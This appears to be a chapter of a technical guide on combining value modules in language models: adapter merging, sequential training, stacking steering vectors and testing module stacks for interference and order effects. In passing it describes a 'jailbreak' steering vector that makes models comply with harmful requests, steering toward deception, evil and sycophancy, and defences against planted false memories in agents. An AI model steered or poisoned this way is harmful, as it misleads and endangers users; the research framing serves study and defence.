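Tang and colleagues argue that safety is usually the value that degrades, because it depends on a narrow set of weight directions that other training easily overwrites. They also propose a tool that uses the first 10% of an adapter's training to predict whether to merge it, reduce its weight, remove the conflicting parts or keep it separate. However, their figures come from a simulator and small pilot runs, so the paper is more useful for its method of measuring retention than as evidence of how often safety degrades.

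Two adapters can interfere even when their weight changes are almost perpendicular, since one may alter the activations that the other depends on. Comparing the weight changes takes little compute and can reveal likely problems, but a builder still has to test the merged model's responses.

### Training adapters not to interfere

*Learning Not to Interfere* (Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues, 2026) attributes interference to the way developers train each specialist model. Ordinary training rewards a model for doing well on its own task but doesn't limit how its new weights affect other inputs. In one example, an image classifier read house numbers with 97.6% accuracy, but this fell to 41.0% when the researchers added the weight changes from seven other classifiers.

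Their method, Resolving Interference, gives each specialist some further training before the merge. It has two aims:

- On inputs from its own task, the specialist should make the same predictions as before.
- On inputs from the other tasks, it should make the same predictions as the base model.

The training minimises the sum of the two differences. It needs example inputs for every task but no correct answers. After the seven other classifiers were trained this way, adding their weight changes reduced the house-number classifier's accuracy only to 94.9%.

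Ramesh and colleagues also merged five language models that specialised in following instructions, writing code, mathematics, safety and multilingual reasoning. The table shows average scores for the versions based on Llama 3.1 8B. The separate specialists averaged 66.5 when each was scored on its own test.

| Merging method | Without the extra training | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled sum | 65.1 | 66.9 |
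| TIES | 64.7 | 67.6 |
| TSVM | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| AdaMerging | 58.4 | 68.9 |

AdaMerging chooses the merging weights automatically, and most of its improvement was in instruction following, where its score rose from 18.1 to 60.1. On Gemma 2 9B, the best average rose only from 71.3 to 72.1. The extra training used the test questions without their answers, which may have helped a little. In the image experiments, training on separate validation images gave nearly as much improvement.

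These merges did not reduce safety. The safety specialist scored 84.6 on its own, and every merged Llama model scored at least 89, with or without the extra training. Merging therefore does not always weaken safety, although the ordinary three-value merge above did reduce harmlessness.

The method suits specialists with different inputs better than it suits values. A mathematics model can leave answers to poetry requests unchanged, but honesty and tone apply to nearly every response. If an honesty adapter and a tone adapter receive the same requests, each is trained both to change its answers and to keep them the same. Ramesh and colleagues allow for a compromise where inputs overlap, but they did not test several values that all applied to the same requests. Adding a value later could also mean retraining the existing adapters, since none of them has learned to leave answers to the new value's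 inputs unchanged.

### Training for one value after another

Instead of merging, a developer can train one model on each value in turn, but this often makes the model forget some of what it learned earlier. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B in three stages. Its honesty score rose from 53.5 to 56.0 after training on helpfulness and honesty, then fell to 52.2 after training on helpfulness and harmlessness. The final model gained 12.21% overall, compared with 14.56% for a RESM merge.

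A sequentially trained model in the VC-Soup experiments did far worse, scoring −13.9 on honesty, compared with −3.2 for the untrained model. In a sample response, it kept repeating nearly the same sentences, so the training may have damaged its writing in general. Neither experiment compared different orders.

Those that did suggest that the last value has an advantage. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an earlier finding that safety fell more when training on another task followed safety training than when it came first. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, trained for harmlessness and helpfulness in both orders:

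| Order | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 88.07 | 71.12 |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 92.69 | 61.87 |

Each value scored higher when it was trained last, even though the method is designed to protect the earlier value by confining later training to directions in the weights that hardly affect it. A small step in those directions should leave the earlier value's score almost unchanged, but a larger step can make those directions start to matter. Lin and colleagues therefore test how far the earlier value's reward shifts before deciding how many directions to allow.

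Training for harmlessness first can work better overall than training for it last. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, the harmlessness-first order averaged 86.25%, compared with 82.09% for the reverse order. Both orders beat standard preference training.

Even the order of later tasks unrelated to safety can affect how much of a model's safety remains. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) trained a Llama model on general instructions, medical questions, mathematics and reading comprehension. With randomly chosen training examples, attacks on the final model succeeded 7.8% of the time when reading comprehension came last and 15.5% when mathematics came last. With a method that discourages changes to weights the model already relies on, the order with mathematics last was slightly safer, at 12.8%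 compared with 15.5%. The paper's own method of choosing examples kept the attack success rate at about 1% in both orders, so protecting safety during training mattered more than task order.

### One merged model or separate modules

Merging has strong practical advantages. A merged model is the same size as the base model and runs at the same speed, however many values the builder adds. It needs no router or extra model calls, and it can stream its responses as usual.

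The main objection to merging is that it makes each value hard to inspect. In a chain of rewriters, a builder can check the log to see which module removed a warning, but a merged model has no intermediate text to log. The builder also cannot expect to find each value in its own part of the weights. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that the weight changes from more than one kind of safety training were entangled with other changes.

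A faulty adapter is easy to miss after a merge because merging sound adapters can also lower performance. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) merged four sound adapters into a Llama model one after another, and the model's score on school mathematics problems fell by 10.5 percentage points. When one of the adapters was defective, the score fell by 21.7 points. Someone who saw only the larger drop might blame interference for all of it. Testing each adapter alone before merging would help separate the two causes.

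How hard it is to remove a value depends on the merging method. With a weighted sum, a builder who has kept the safety adapter can subtract its weighted change, wΔ, and recover exactly the model that the other adapters would have produced with their existing weights. This doesn't work with TIES, so the builder has to merge the original adapters again without safety. In the two-weight example, subtracting safety's full change from the TIES result gives (1.0, 0.1), but the helpfulness adapter alone would give (0.8, −0.4).

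Rebuilding can also help find the cause of a fault. With five adapters, a builder can make five merged models, leaving out a different adapter each time, and run the same tests on all of them. If honesty recovers only when the tone adapter is missing, the tone adapter is the likely cause. This requires no training, but it can miss a fault that either of two adapters would cause on its own.

Merging works best for values that should influence every response and seldom change, such as a general tone. A rule that differs between customers is easier to manage in a separate module. Strict requirements also need a separate check. A privacy adapter can make a model less likely to reveal an address, but only a guardrail that reads the finished response can block an address the model still includes.

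## Applying several steering vectors at once

Steering vectors do not change a model's weights, so an operator can switch a value on or off for each response. But several vectors acting on the same activations can interfere with one another, much as merged weight changes do.

### From contrasting examples to a vector

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates the activations from the one before. To make a steering vector for a trait, researchers run the model on two sets of examples that differ mainly in that trait and record the activations at one layer. The vector is the average activation for examples with the trait minus the average for examples without it.

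Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, made a conciseness vector from 540 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair were identical except that one ended with an instruction such as "Be concise". They then scaled the vector to a length of 1, so that the size of the push depends only on the strength α.

Adding vectors a and b to an activation h at the same layer, with strengths α and β, gives h + αa + βb, which is the same in either order, as *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) notes. If the vectors are added at different layers, the choice of layers also sets the order, because the model runs earlier layers first. Adding a at layer 10 and b at layer 15 gives F(h + αa) + βb, where F is everything the model computes in between, so b is added to activations that a has already changed.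 Swapping the layers gives F(h + βb) + αa, which is generally different.

### How one vector changes another's trait

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, the honesty direction was a = (1, 0), and the warmth direction was b = (−0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1. We measure how strongly an activation expresses a trait by taking the dot product of the activation and the trait's direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

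The dot product of the two directions is 1 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −0.6, so each unit of warmth lowers honesty by 0.6, and each unit of honesty lowers warmth by the same amount. Adding honesty with a strength of 3 and warmth with a strength of 2 changes the traits by:

- Honesty: 3 + 2 × (−0.6) = 1.8
- Warmth: 2 + 3 × (−0.6) = 0.2

The spillover removes 40% of the intended change in honesty and 90% of the intended change in warmth. If the directions were perpendicular (dot product 0), both traits would change by the full amount.

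A builder could compensate by raising the strengths to about 6.6 for honesty and 5.9 for warmth, which changes honesty by 3 and warmth by 2. But this moves the activation 5.6 units, compared with 3.6 for perpendicular vectors. Large moves can make the model's text incoherent.

Real traits can overlap almost this much. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) scaled vectors for five tones to the same length and compared them at one layer of Llama 3.2 3B. The dot product was −0.45 for the concise and expert tones and 0.46 for the casual and empathetic ones. These figures varied with depth, so a pair could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and opposed at another. Unscaled vectors also differ in length. Among five personality traits, the longest vector at layer 7 was 2.8 times as long as the shortest, which would let one trait dominate a simple sum.

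Another remedy is to subtract from one vector the part that lies along the other, but this may not be enough. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about fictional characters that each had two behaviours. One character, for example, explained science like a playful rubber duck and also discouraged human friendships. Steering a model towards the first behaviour also brought out the second, at peak rates of 60% to 90% of responses, depending on the character. After the researchers removed the overlap between the vectors, the peak rates were still 60% to 80%. They had deliberately linked the behaviours, so ordinary models may show much less spillover, but a dot product of 0 does not guarantee there will be none.

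### The disagreement over simple addition

In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) combined vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat: agreeableness, opposition to immigration, political sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), wealth-seeking and myopia (preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later). The model answered two-option questions, and its score was the share of answers that matched the behaviour. Every vector except the one for sycophancy worked when applied alone.

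The researchers then combined all five into one vector and applied it at layer 15. They tried eight versions, using either the sum or the average, with or without scaling each vector to its best strength, and either adding or subtracting the result. Only myopia kept a substantial effect in the intended direction. Wealth-seeking lost its effect, and opposition to immigration often moved the wrong way. Some versions made the model give the same answer to nearly every question.

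Adding the vectors separately, at layers 11 to 15, worked better. Myopia and wealth-seeking changed about as much as when each was steered alone, while the changes in agreeableness and opposition to immigration were smaller and less reliable. At moderate strengths, the model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points.

In September 2026, Kang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They steered two Llama and two Qwen models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, for language, conciseness and "jailbreak" (complying with harmful requests). They tested each vector alone at four layers and five strengths, then used the results to choose a layer and strength for each attribute. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they added language at layer 6 at strength 4, and jailbreak and conciseness at layer 14 at strength 6.

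The researchers compared these combinations with asking for the same attributes in the prompt. Steering for language and jailbreak together beat prompting on average in all four models, as did steering for all three attributes. Steering for language and conciseness generally did worse. The researchers suggest that earlier attempts failed because of poorly chosen layers and strengths, and that vectors may also need to be nearly perpendicular. Their own vectors mostly were, although those for language and conciseness overlapped slightly at later layers.

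The 2024 results partly support this explanation, since the same vectors in the same model did better at separate layers than when combined. But the comparison favoured separate layers, because Van der Weij and colleagues tried 81 overall strengths for the separate vectors and only one for each combined version. Half of the combined versions were also averages, which reduce each vector to a fifth of its strength, so we would expect some weak effects.

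Sharing a layer cannot fully explain the interference between steering vectors. The jailbreak and conciseness vectors shared a layer in every model Kang and colleagues tested, yet the three-way combination still beat prompting. Van der Weij and colleagues had also searched for each vector's best strength at the layer they used.

The two studies also differ in other ways, including the number of vectors, the models and the measure of success. Outperforming a prompt is easier for jailbreak than for conciseness, because models usually refuse when a prompt asks them to comply with a harmful request, but conciseness is easy to request. Addition generally did worse than prompting on conciseness. Better layers and strengths probably explain some of the disagreement, but neither study isolates their effect. A fairer test would use the same vectors in the same model and tune the strengths equally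 carefully for one shared layer and for separate layers.

### ORBIT's rotation

ORBIT rotates activations instead of only adding to them. For each trait, it uses the average difference described above and a second direction that captures the main remaining variation between the examples. Together, the directions for all the traits define a small subspace, which plays the role of the plane in the two-number example. ORBIT then repeats these steps for each new token, at two points in every layer:

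1. Measure each trait with a dot product.
2. Weight each trait by how far it is below zero. A trait at or above zero gets no weight.
3. Add the trait directions, using these weights, to get a target direction. If no trait has any weight, leave the activation unchanged.
4. Split the activation into the part inside the subspace and the rest.
5. Turn the inside part to point along the target without changing its length, then add back the rest.

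Suppose the activation is (−1, −2), with the honesty and warmth directions from the earlier example. Both traits measure −1, so they get equal weight and the target points along (0.4, 0.8). Rotating the activation to that direction gives (1, 2), where both traits measure 1.

The rotation can raise one trait while lowering the other. At (−1, −1), honesty is −1 and warmth is −0.2, so the target leans towards honesty. The rotation raises honesty to 1.39 but lowers warmth to −0.63. An immediate second rotation would raise warmth but lower honesty to −0.85. A real model does other computation between rotations, so this back-and-forth may not occur.

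Ghasemi and colleagues tested ORBIT on five tones and on five personality traits: deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini scored each response out of 10 for how strongly it showed the target attributes. The table shows the average scores for Llama 3.2 3B.

| Attributes steered together | No steering | Addition | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tones | 5.06 | 5.72 | 5.94 |
| Three tones | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 |
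| Two personality traits | 1.76 | 2.50 | 4.03 |
| Three personality traits | 1.92 | 2.33 | 3.75 |

ORBIT's lead was large for personality traits but small for tones. On the other two models, addition scored slightly higher for three tones. With two or three personality traits, coherence was about 93 out of 100 without steering, 89 to 90 with ORBIT, and 86 to 88 with addition.

Much of ORBIT's gain comes from an optional step that adds a small push towards the weaker traits after the rotation. On Qwen2.5 7B, pairs of personality traits scored about 1.7 on average without steering, 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the push. Making the push four times as strong cut coherence from 82.2 to 30.5.

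Using a single rotation also avoids an ordering problem. With separate rotations for empathy and sycophancy, empathy scored 6.75 when its rotation came first and 7.31 when it came last. Sycophancy stayed close to its unsteered score of 1.94 in both orders. ORBIT, which uses a single rotation, scored 8.75 for empathy and 3.44 for sycophancy.

ORBIT needs no training, but it takes more computation per token than adding vectors at one layer. Most of its scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within three percentage points of the unsteered model's.

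### Contextual gates

A contextual gate sets a vector's strength according to the current activation. In October 2026, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, extended this idea to several attributes at once:

1. Extract one direction d for each attribute at every layer, and keep these directions fixed.
2. Give each attribute a gate at every layer, which calculates the strength α = w·h + c. Training sets the vector w and the number c.
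3. Train each attribute's gates separately on 60 example responses that show the attribute, without changing the model's weights.
4. Switch on the gates for all the chosen attributes and train them together on responses that show the whole combination.
5. During generation, calculate every strength at a layer from the same activation, then add α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ and so on.

For example, a gate with w = −d and c = 2 adds 3 units to an activation where the trait measures −1 and nothing where it already measures 2, so the trait ends at 2 in both cases.

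Step 4 matters because a gate trained alone has never received activations changed by another attribute's vector. In the honesty and warmth example, separately trained gates might supply strengths of 3 and 2, which change the traits by only 1.8 and 0.2. Joint training could find strengths of 6.6 and 5.9, which make up for the spillover.

The researchers tested nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, combining each of nine languages with each of 14 behaviours. The table shows average scores out of 100. These scores combine success on both attributes with the relevance of the response, unless the attribute's score already covers relevance.

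| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Second gate trained while the first stays fixed | 78.3 |
| Asking in the prompt | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Addition with constant strength | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |

Addition's low score does not refute Kang and colleagues, because this version used one strength per attribute at every layer instead of choosing a suitable layer for each. ORBIT's result is harder to reconcile with its earlier lead over addition. The earlier tests did not steer language, which may explain part of the difference. ORBIT beat addition 77.9 to 70.6 when the target language was English but lost 32.6 to 42.3 when it was Japanese.

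Adding the vectors at constant strength also severely damaged general knowledge. On four multiple-choice tests, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 74.6% without steering, 65.6% with jointly trained gates for two attributes, and 32.0% with constant-strength addition, which is about what guessing would achieve.

Joint training for a pair took about four and a half minutes on one data-centre graphics processor, after separate training of about four minutes per attribute. The training time matters less than the number of combinations, because each one needs its own joint training. Five values have 26 possible combinations of two or more, so a builder who lets operators switch values on and off might need 26 sets of gates. The gates also did less well on unfamiliar input. With prompts in seven languages not used in training, they averaged 68 for combinations of language and style, compared with 79 for prompting,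 so a builder has reason to try a plain prompt first.

### How far the results apply to values

Many of the attributes in these studies are not values. The table separates those closest to values from the rest.

| Study | Closest to values | Language, style or form |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Weij and colleagues | Agreeableness, opposition to immigration, sycophancy, wealth-seeking, myopia | None |
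| Kang and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | Language, conciseness |
| Ghasemi and colleagues | Deception, evil, empathy, sycophancy | Humour and the five tones |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Refusal, truthfulness, social bias, toxicity | Language, formality, humour, step-by-step reasoning |

The best results provide little evidence about combining two values. Every pair in Gurgurov and colleagues' main test included a language, and every three-way combination had one language, one style and one safety attribute. They did not test truthfulness with refusal, for example. Ghasemi and colleagues combined traits such as deception and evil, but they strengthened traits that a value module would suppress. When they strengthened one attribute and suppressed another, both attributes were tones. The casual tone's score rose from 1.50 to 8.19 and the expert tone's fell from 7.31 to 1.41,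 while coherence fell from 94.7 to 84.4.

Values may also overlap more than language and behaviour do. Psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite. Benevolence is near universalism (concern for all people and for nature), while self-direction is opposite conformity. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 20 of these values and compared their directions with the circle. The match was partial but clear for methods that use average differences between examples, with a correlation of up to 0.51. With these methods, steering towards one value tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones.

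The match was weaker in models trained to follow instructions, the kind most products use. Vectors trained directly to produce the desired answers steered their target value about as well, but their directions did not significantly match the circle, and their effects on other values were harder to predict. A builder who scores each vector only on its target value would miss this difference.

*VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports the same kind of conflict when steering towards several values at once. Conformity could fall under strong steering towards universalism, even when the target was to raise both. Personality traits may overlap too, since *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a finding that the directions for the five main personality traits are not independent.

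A builder who wants to steer for two values should compare their vectors at each candidate layer before choosing strengths. If the vectors are nearly perpendicular, adding them at low strength is worth trying. If they point in strongly opposed directions, jointly trained gates might compensate, but it may be easier to steer for one value and enforce the other with a rewriter or a guardrail.

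## Testing a stack for interference and order effects

Predictions about how modules will combine can be wrong, so a builder has to test the actual responses. Testing the finished stack shows whether it meets its requirements, but not which module caused a failure. Testing each module separately misses how the modules affect one another, which is why such tests understated the false refusals of Alotaibi and Ahmed's assembled stack.

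### Which conditions to run

A condition is one arrangement of modules. Every condition uses the same drafts, so differences in the scores come from the modules and not from the material. A basic plan covers:

- no modules
- each module alone
- each pair of modules, in both orders
- the full stack, in the planned order

The builder scores every value in every condition, including values that no active module serves, because a tone module may lower honesty even when no honesty module is present. Interference can also weaken one module's effect and not another's, which is why Tang and colleagues calculate retention separately for each adapter. The builder also scores requirements that belong to no module, such as keeping the draft's main facts.

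| Conditions | Three modules | Five modules |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 1 | 1 |
| Each module alone | 3 | 5 |
| Each pair in both orders | 6 | 20 |
| Full stack in the planned order | 1 | 1 |
| **Basic plan** | **11** | **27** |
| Other orders of the full stack | 5 | 119 |
| Every order of every set of three or four out of five | – | 180 |
| **Everything** | **16** | **326** |

For n modules, the basic plan has n² + 2 conditions. With 400 drafts and three runs of each condition, five modules produce 32,400 responses under the basic plan and 391,200 if the builder tests every subset in every order. Three modules are few enough to test completely. With five, it makes sense to run the basic plan first and try other orders only if the planned order fails or a pair shows a large order effect.

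When modules edit finished text, testers can reuse saved outputs, because "A then B" starts with the output of A alone. For five such modules, this cuts the basic plan from 50 module runs per draft to 28. Adapters merged in a single weighted sum have no order, so each pair needs one condition instead of two. For five adapters, this cuts the basic plan from 27 conditions to 17.

The choice of drafts matters as much as the number of conditions. If a privacy module changes 5% of ordinary drafts and a safety module independently changes 10%, both change only 0.5% of them, or two drafts in 400, so a test on ordinary drafts would show almost nothing about how the two interact. The builder needs a second set in which each draft calls for edits from several modules. Ordinary drafts are still needed to estimate how often users will encounter a fault.

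The format of the test prompts can also hide interference. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) found that interference between merged weight changes depended on the inputs as well as the tasks. A merge could appear free of interference when the test prompts used the training data's template, yet still show interference on prompts without it. The paper recommends testing merges on unformatted prompts like those the deployed model will receive.

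### The interaction between two modules

Let s(A, B) be the score on some value when A and B both run, s(A) and s(B) the scores with one module alone, and s(none) the score with neither. The interaction is

I = s(A, B) − s(A) − s(B) + s(none).

Suppose responses score 60 for honesty with no modules, 80 with an honesty module, 58 with a tone module and 70 with both. The honesty module alone adds 20 points and the tone module alone subtracts 2, so we would expect a score of 78 with both. The actual score is 8 points lower, so the interaction is 70 − 80 − 58 + 60 = −8.

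The honesty module's score drops by 10 points when the tone module joins it. The tone module causes two points of that loss even when it runs alone, so recovering them means changing the tone module. The other eight points are lost only when the modules run together, so a different order might help. The builder should calculate this interaction separately for each order.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the same idea for three instructions in a prompt, which set the format, the persona and the urgency. It adds each instruction's separate effect to the baseline and subtracts the total from the actual score. With three modules, though, this figure mixes the interactions between pairs with any effect that needs all three modules. To isolate the latter, the builder can calculate

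s(A, B, C) − s(A, B) − s(A, C) − s(B, C) + s(A) + s(B) + s(C) − s(none),

using the pairs in the same relative order as in the full stack. For three modules, the basic plan already includes every score in this formula.

A negative interaction is not always a fault. If two modules each raise a score from 60 to 90 by correcting mostly the same responses, adding their effects predicts 120, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Even a perfect combined score of 100 would give an interaction of −20. Before treating a negative interaction as evidence of damage, the builder should check whether the pair scores lower than the better module alone.

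### Order-free error and order sensitivity

Kolbeinsson and colleagues summarise each pair with two numbers. If the scores run from 0 to 1, and s(A, B) now means that A runs first, they are:

- Order-free error = 1 − the higher of s(A, B) and s(B, A)
- Order sensitivity = |s(A, B) − s(B, A)|

The first measures how far the better order falls short of a perfect score, and the second how much a builder could lose by choosing the wrong order. (The paper's printed formula for order-free error takes the lower score, but its text and results use the higher one.)

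All 417 combinations changed a model's weights, mainly those of Llama 3 8B, so the measures can be used on a stack of rewriters but the figures do not apply to one. The table shows how well the edited facts survived. MEMIT edits many facts at once, and Wanda compresses a model by setting its less important weights (here 25%) to zero. RMU, Gradient Difference and Gradient Ascent are "unlearning" methods, which remove hazardous knowledge.

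| Pair | Editing first | Editing second | Order-free error | Order sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT and Wanda | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| MEMIT and RMU | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning and Gradient Difference | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuning and Gradient Ascent | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

The last row shows why both numbers are needed. Fine-tuning paired with Gradient Ascent has low order sensitivity only because the edits fail in both orders. Fine-tuning paired with Gradient Difference has almost no order-free error, but a builder who applied the edits first would lose most of them.

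Across the three editing methods, Gradient Difference had order sensitivities of 0.40 to 0.67, while RMU's never exceeded 0.01. Gradient Difference trains the model to make hazardous text less likely and to keep its predictions on unrelated text. RMU disturbs the activations only for inputs about the hazardous subject. RMU and MEMIT normally changed different layers, but they combined just as well when the researchers made them change the same ones, so the narrowness of the changes seems to have mattered more than their location.

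On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the MEMIT and Wanda combination scored 0.59 in both orders. Someone who used MMLU to check the model would therefore not have noticed that a quarter of the edits' success depended on the order.

Unlike the two measures, the interaction formula compares the pair with each module alone. Edit success was 0.89 with MEMIT alone, 0.02 with Wanda alone, and 0.02 with no changes. The interaction is therefore −0.19 when MEMIT runs first and +0.06 when it runs second. The gain may not be real, since compressing the edited model very lightly, which should hardly change it, also raised edit success, to 0.94.

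The gap between the two orders varies with the pruning level and the model. When Wanda removed 35% of the weights instead of 25%, the two orders scored 0.85 and 0.86. Heavier pruning should do more damage, so the 0.70 at 25% may be peculiar to that setting. The gap was about 0.05 on the instruction-tuned Llama, and 0.01 or less on a Mistral and a Yi model. A builder who finds a large order effect should repeat the test at neighbouring settings before redesigning the stack around it.

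Results for pairs of methods also failed to predict the results for three together. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tried all six orders of MEMIT, Wanda and RMU. On the original Llama model, edit success was 99.5% for MEMIT, then Wanda, then RMU, even though MEMIT followed by Wanda had given only 70%. On the instruction-following version, the full sequence did worse than its pairs. RMU followed by MEMIT scored 89% and MEMIT followed by Wanda scored 94%, but RMU, then MEMIT, then Wanda scored 75%. Testing pairs helps locate a fault but cannot replace testing the full stack.

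### Testing fewer orders

If the planned order of five modules fails, the builder doesn't need to try the other 119. Software testers face the same problem with devices that operators can connect in any order. *Testing Event Sequences*, from the US standards institute NIST, notes that when failures involved a sequence of events, the trigger was usually one event happening at some point before another, not immediately before it.

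Two tests therefore cover both orders of every pair, because any order and its reverse put each pair both ways round. Eight tests cover every possible order of every three modules out of five:

ABCDE, EDCBA, BAEDC, CEABD, DEABC, CDBAE, AECDB, BDCEA.

This method suits faults that either happen or don't, such as a missing disclaimer. It works less well for scores that shift by a few points, because each order changes many pairs at once, and a lower score does not show which pair caused it.

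Statisticians have a method for that, developed for experiments in which the order of adding ingredients matters, as in some chemical reactions. The usual model starts with an average score and adjusts it for each pair of components. For components A and B, it adds a fixed effect if A comes before B and subtracts the same effect if A comes after B. Suppose the average is 80, the effect of A before B is +3, the effect of B before C is −2, and the order of A and C makes no difference. The order A, B, C then scores 80 + 3 − 2 = 81, and A, C, B scores 80 + 3 + 2 = 85.

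Five modules have ten pairs, so the model has 11 unknown numbers, which 12 well-chosen orders are enough to estimate. For four components, *Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (Peng, Mukerjee and Lin, 2018) gives 12 orders that are as informative per test as all 24. When Peng, Mukerjee and Lin assumed that two components affect each other less if others come between them, a standard set of 12 orders for five components kept at least 97% of its efficiency in the cases they tried.

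A builder will usually want to include the order already in use. *Exact optimality and foldover designs in order-of-addition experiments* (Georgiou, Evangelaras and Stylianou, 2026) proves that if any single order is added to such a set, no other design with the same number of tests gives more precise estimates by the standard criterion. For five modules, the enlarged set has 13 orders. Dropping an order from the original set, however, does not always leave the best smaller design.

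They also discuss designs that test every order together with its reverse. These protect the estimates from effects that stay the same when the order is reversed, such as damage that happens whenever the tone module runs third out of five. For five modules, adding the reverses doubles the number of orders from 12 to 24.

All these designs run every module in every test, so they cannot show what happens when a module is absent. The builder still needs to run tests with no modules and with each module alone. The pairwise model can also be wrong. In Kolbeinsson and colleagues' tests on the original Llama model, running Wanda before MEMIT was 24 points better than running it after when only those two methods were used, but about 2 points worse on average when RMU was also used. A builder who chooses an order from the model's estimates should therefore test that exact order.

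### Mistakes in a test of stacked defences

Faults in the test itself can look like interference. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, gives an unusually frank account of several. The study concerns AI agents that store memories of earlier conversations, and defences against attackers who plant false memories. Bhowmik measured what four defences cost when nobody is attacking:

- Sanitization blocks messages that match a list of suspicious phrases.
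- Provenance checking blocks messages that did not come from the user.
- Anomaly detection asks a language model whether each message looks suspicious.
- A reranker asks a language model whether to trust each memory before the agent uses it.

The agent answered 255 questions about five long conversations, with no defence, with each defence alone and with all four together. Bhowmik ran each condition three times. None of the defences measurably reduced accuracy, although the margins of error were between 2.4 and 4.6 percentage points.

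An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker cut accuracy by 4.4 points. In that version, the agent with the reranker used a different language model from the agent without it. When Bhowmik switched the model without using any defence, accuracy fell by 2.9 points. The remaining 1.5 points were too small to distinguish from zero. No calls failed in the earlier version, and all its numbers looked plausible.

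Chance caused differences that were just as misleading. Provenance checking never blocked anything, because every message in the test counted as coming from the user, but accuracy on one conversation was 9 points higher with it than without it. That conversation had only 33 ordinary questions, so the difference was a net change of three answers. It arose because the agent stored different memories on different runs. Across all five conversations, the difference was only 0.8 points.

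Combining the defences disabled one of them, the reranker. Each defence in the stack wrapped around the next, but the reranker needed direct access to the stored memories, so it failed on every question. It produced an error message, and Bhowmik fixed the problem before the reported runs. If the reranker had instead passed every memory without an error, the stack's downsides would have looked smaller than they were, because one of its defences would not have been working.

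Accuracy also didn't reflect how much the reranker interfered with the agent. The reranker withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions without measurably changing overall accuracy. An outside annotator reviewed 50 of the withheld memories and found 26 relevant to the question, but withholding them turned a right answer into a wrong one only three times. Other questions might have depended more on those memories.

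The study is weak evidence about stacking because the defences that screen messages blocked only three messages in each run, so they had few opportunities to interfere with the reranker. The four defences together reduced accuracy no more than anomaly detection did alone, and they increased text token use by 4.5%, the sum of what each added separately.

### Controls

These mistakes suggest four controls for any test of a stack.

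Setting a model's temperature to 0, which should make it choose the most likely token every time, does not make its results repeatable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran the same agents ten times and found that scores still varied at temperature 0, in one case more than at a higher temperature. A gain of 3 percentage points on a single run could be chance. Three runs of each condition are a reasonable minimum, but running them all on the same day can understate the variation. In three of Bhowmik's conversations, the repeated runs were nearly identical, but memories built on different days differed widely, partly because the software put the date in its prompt.

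Running the same draft again does not increase the number of drafts tested. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns that significance tests are unreliable when they treat repeats of the same example as independent. If a model gave the same answers in ten runs, counting the runs as ten samples would make the result look far more certain than it is. Bhowmik took a majority vote over the three runs, so each question counted once, and then compared the conditions question by question.

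The same method works for drafts. Suppose b drafts pass only in the first order and c pass only in the second. If the two numbers are similar, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the orders is about

±1.96 × √(b + c) / n,

where n is the number of drafts. If 48 of 400 drafts change verdict, the margin is about 3.4 percentage points. With 200 drafts, of which 24 change, it is about 4.8.

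The builder should keep the drafting model, the models inside the modules and the judging model unchanged across conditions. If a supplier can update a model without notice, the builder should run the conditions close together and interleave their runs, so that an update doesn't affect only one condition. The builder should also check the judge's verdicts. In Bhowmik's study, an annotator reviewed 52 answers that the automatic scorer had marked as failures and found that 17 were correct refusals in wording the scorer did not recognise.

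A **module that does nothing** sits in the stack like any other but returns its input unchanged. Any difference between this condition and the one with no modules comes from chance or a software fault, so it shows how large a difference must be before it suggests a real effect. Bhowmik's provenance check accidentally served as one of these modules. Tests of rewriters should also include a module that only paraphrases. If honesty falls as much after paraphrasing as after the tone rewriter, the cause is probably rewriting in general, not the attempt to make the tone warmer.

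A test log should record each module's input, output and model, along with any verdict or error. A program can then check that each module received the previous module's output, ran exactly once and used the right model. Bhowmik's program made similar checks on all 135 runs. The log should also distinguish a module that found nothing wrong from one that failed to run. Bhowmik's earlier code treated a failed check as a pass, which would make a broken guardrail look like one with no false alarms.

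### A worked example

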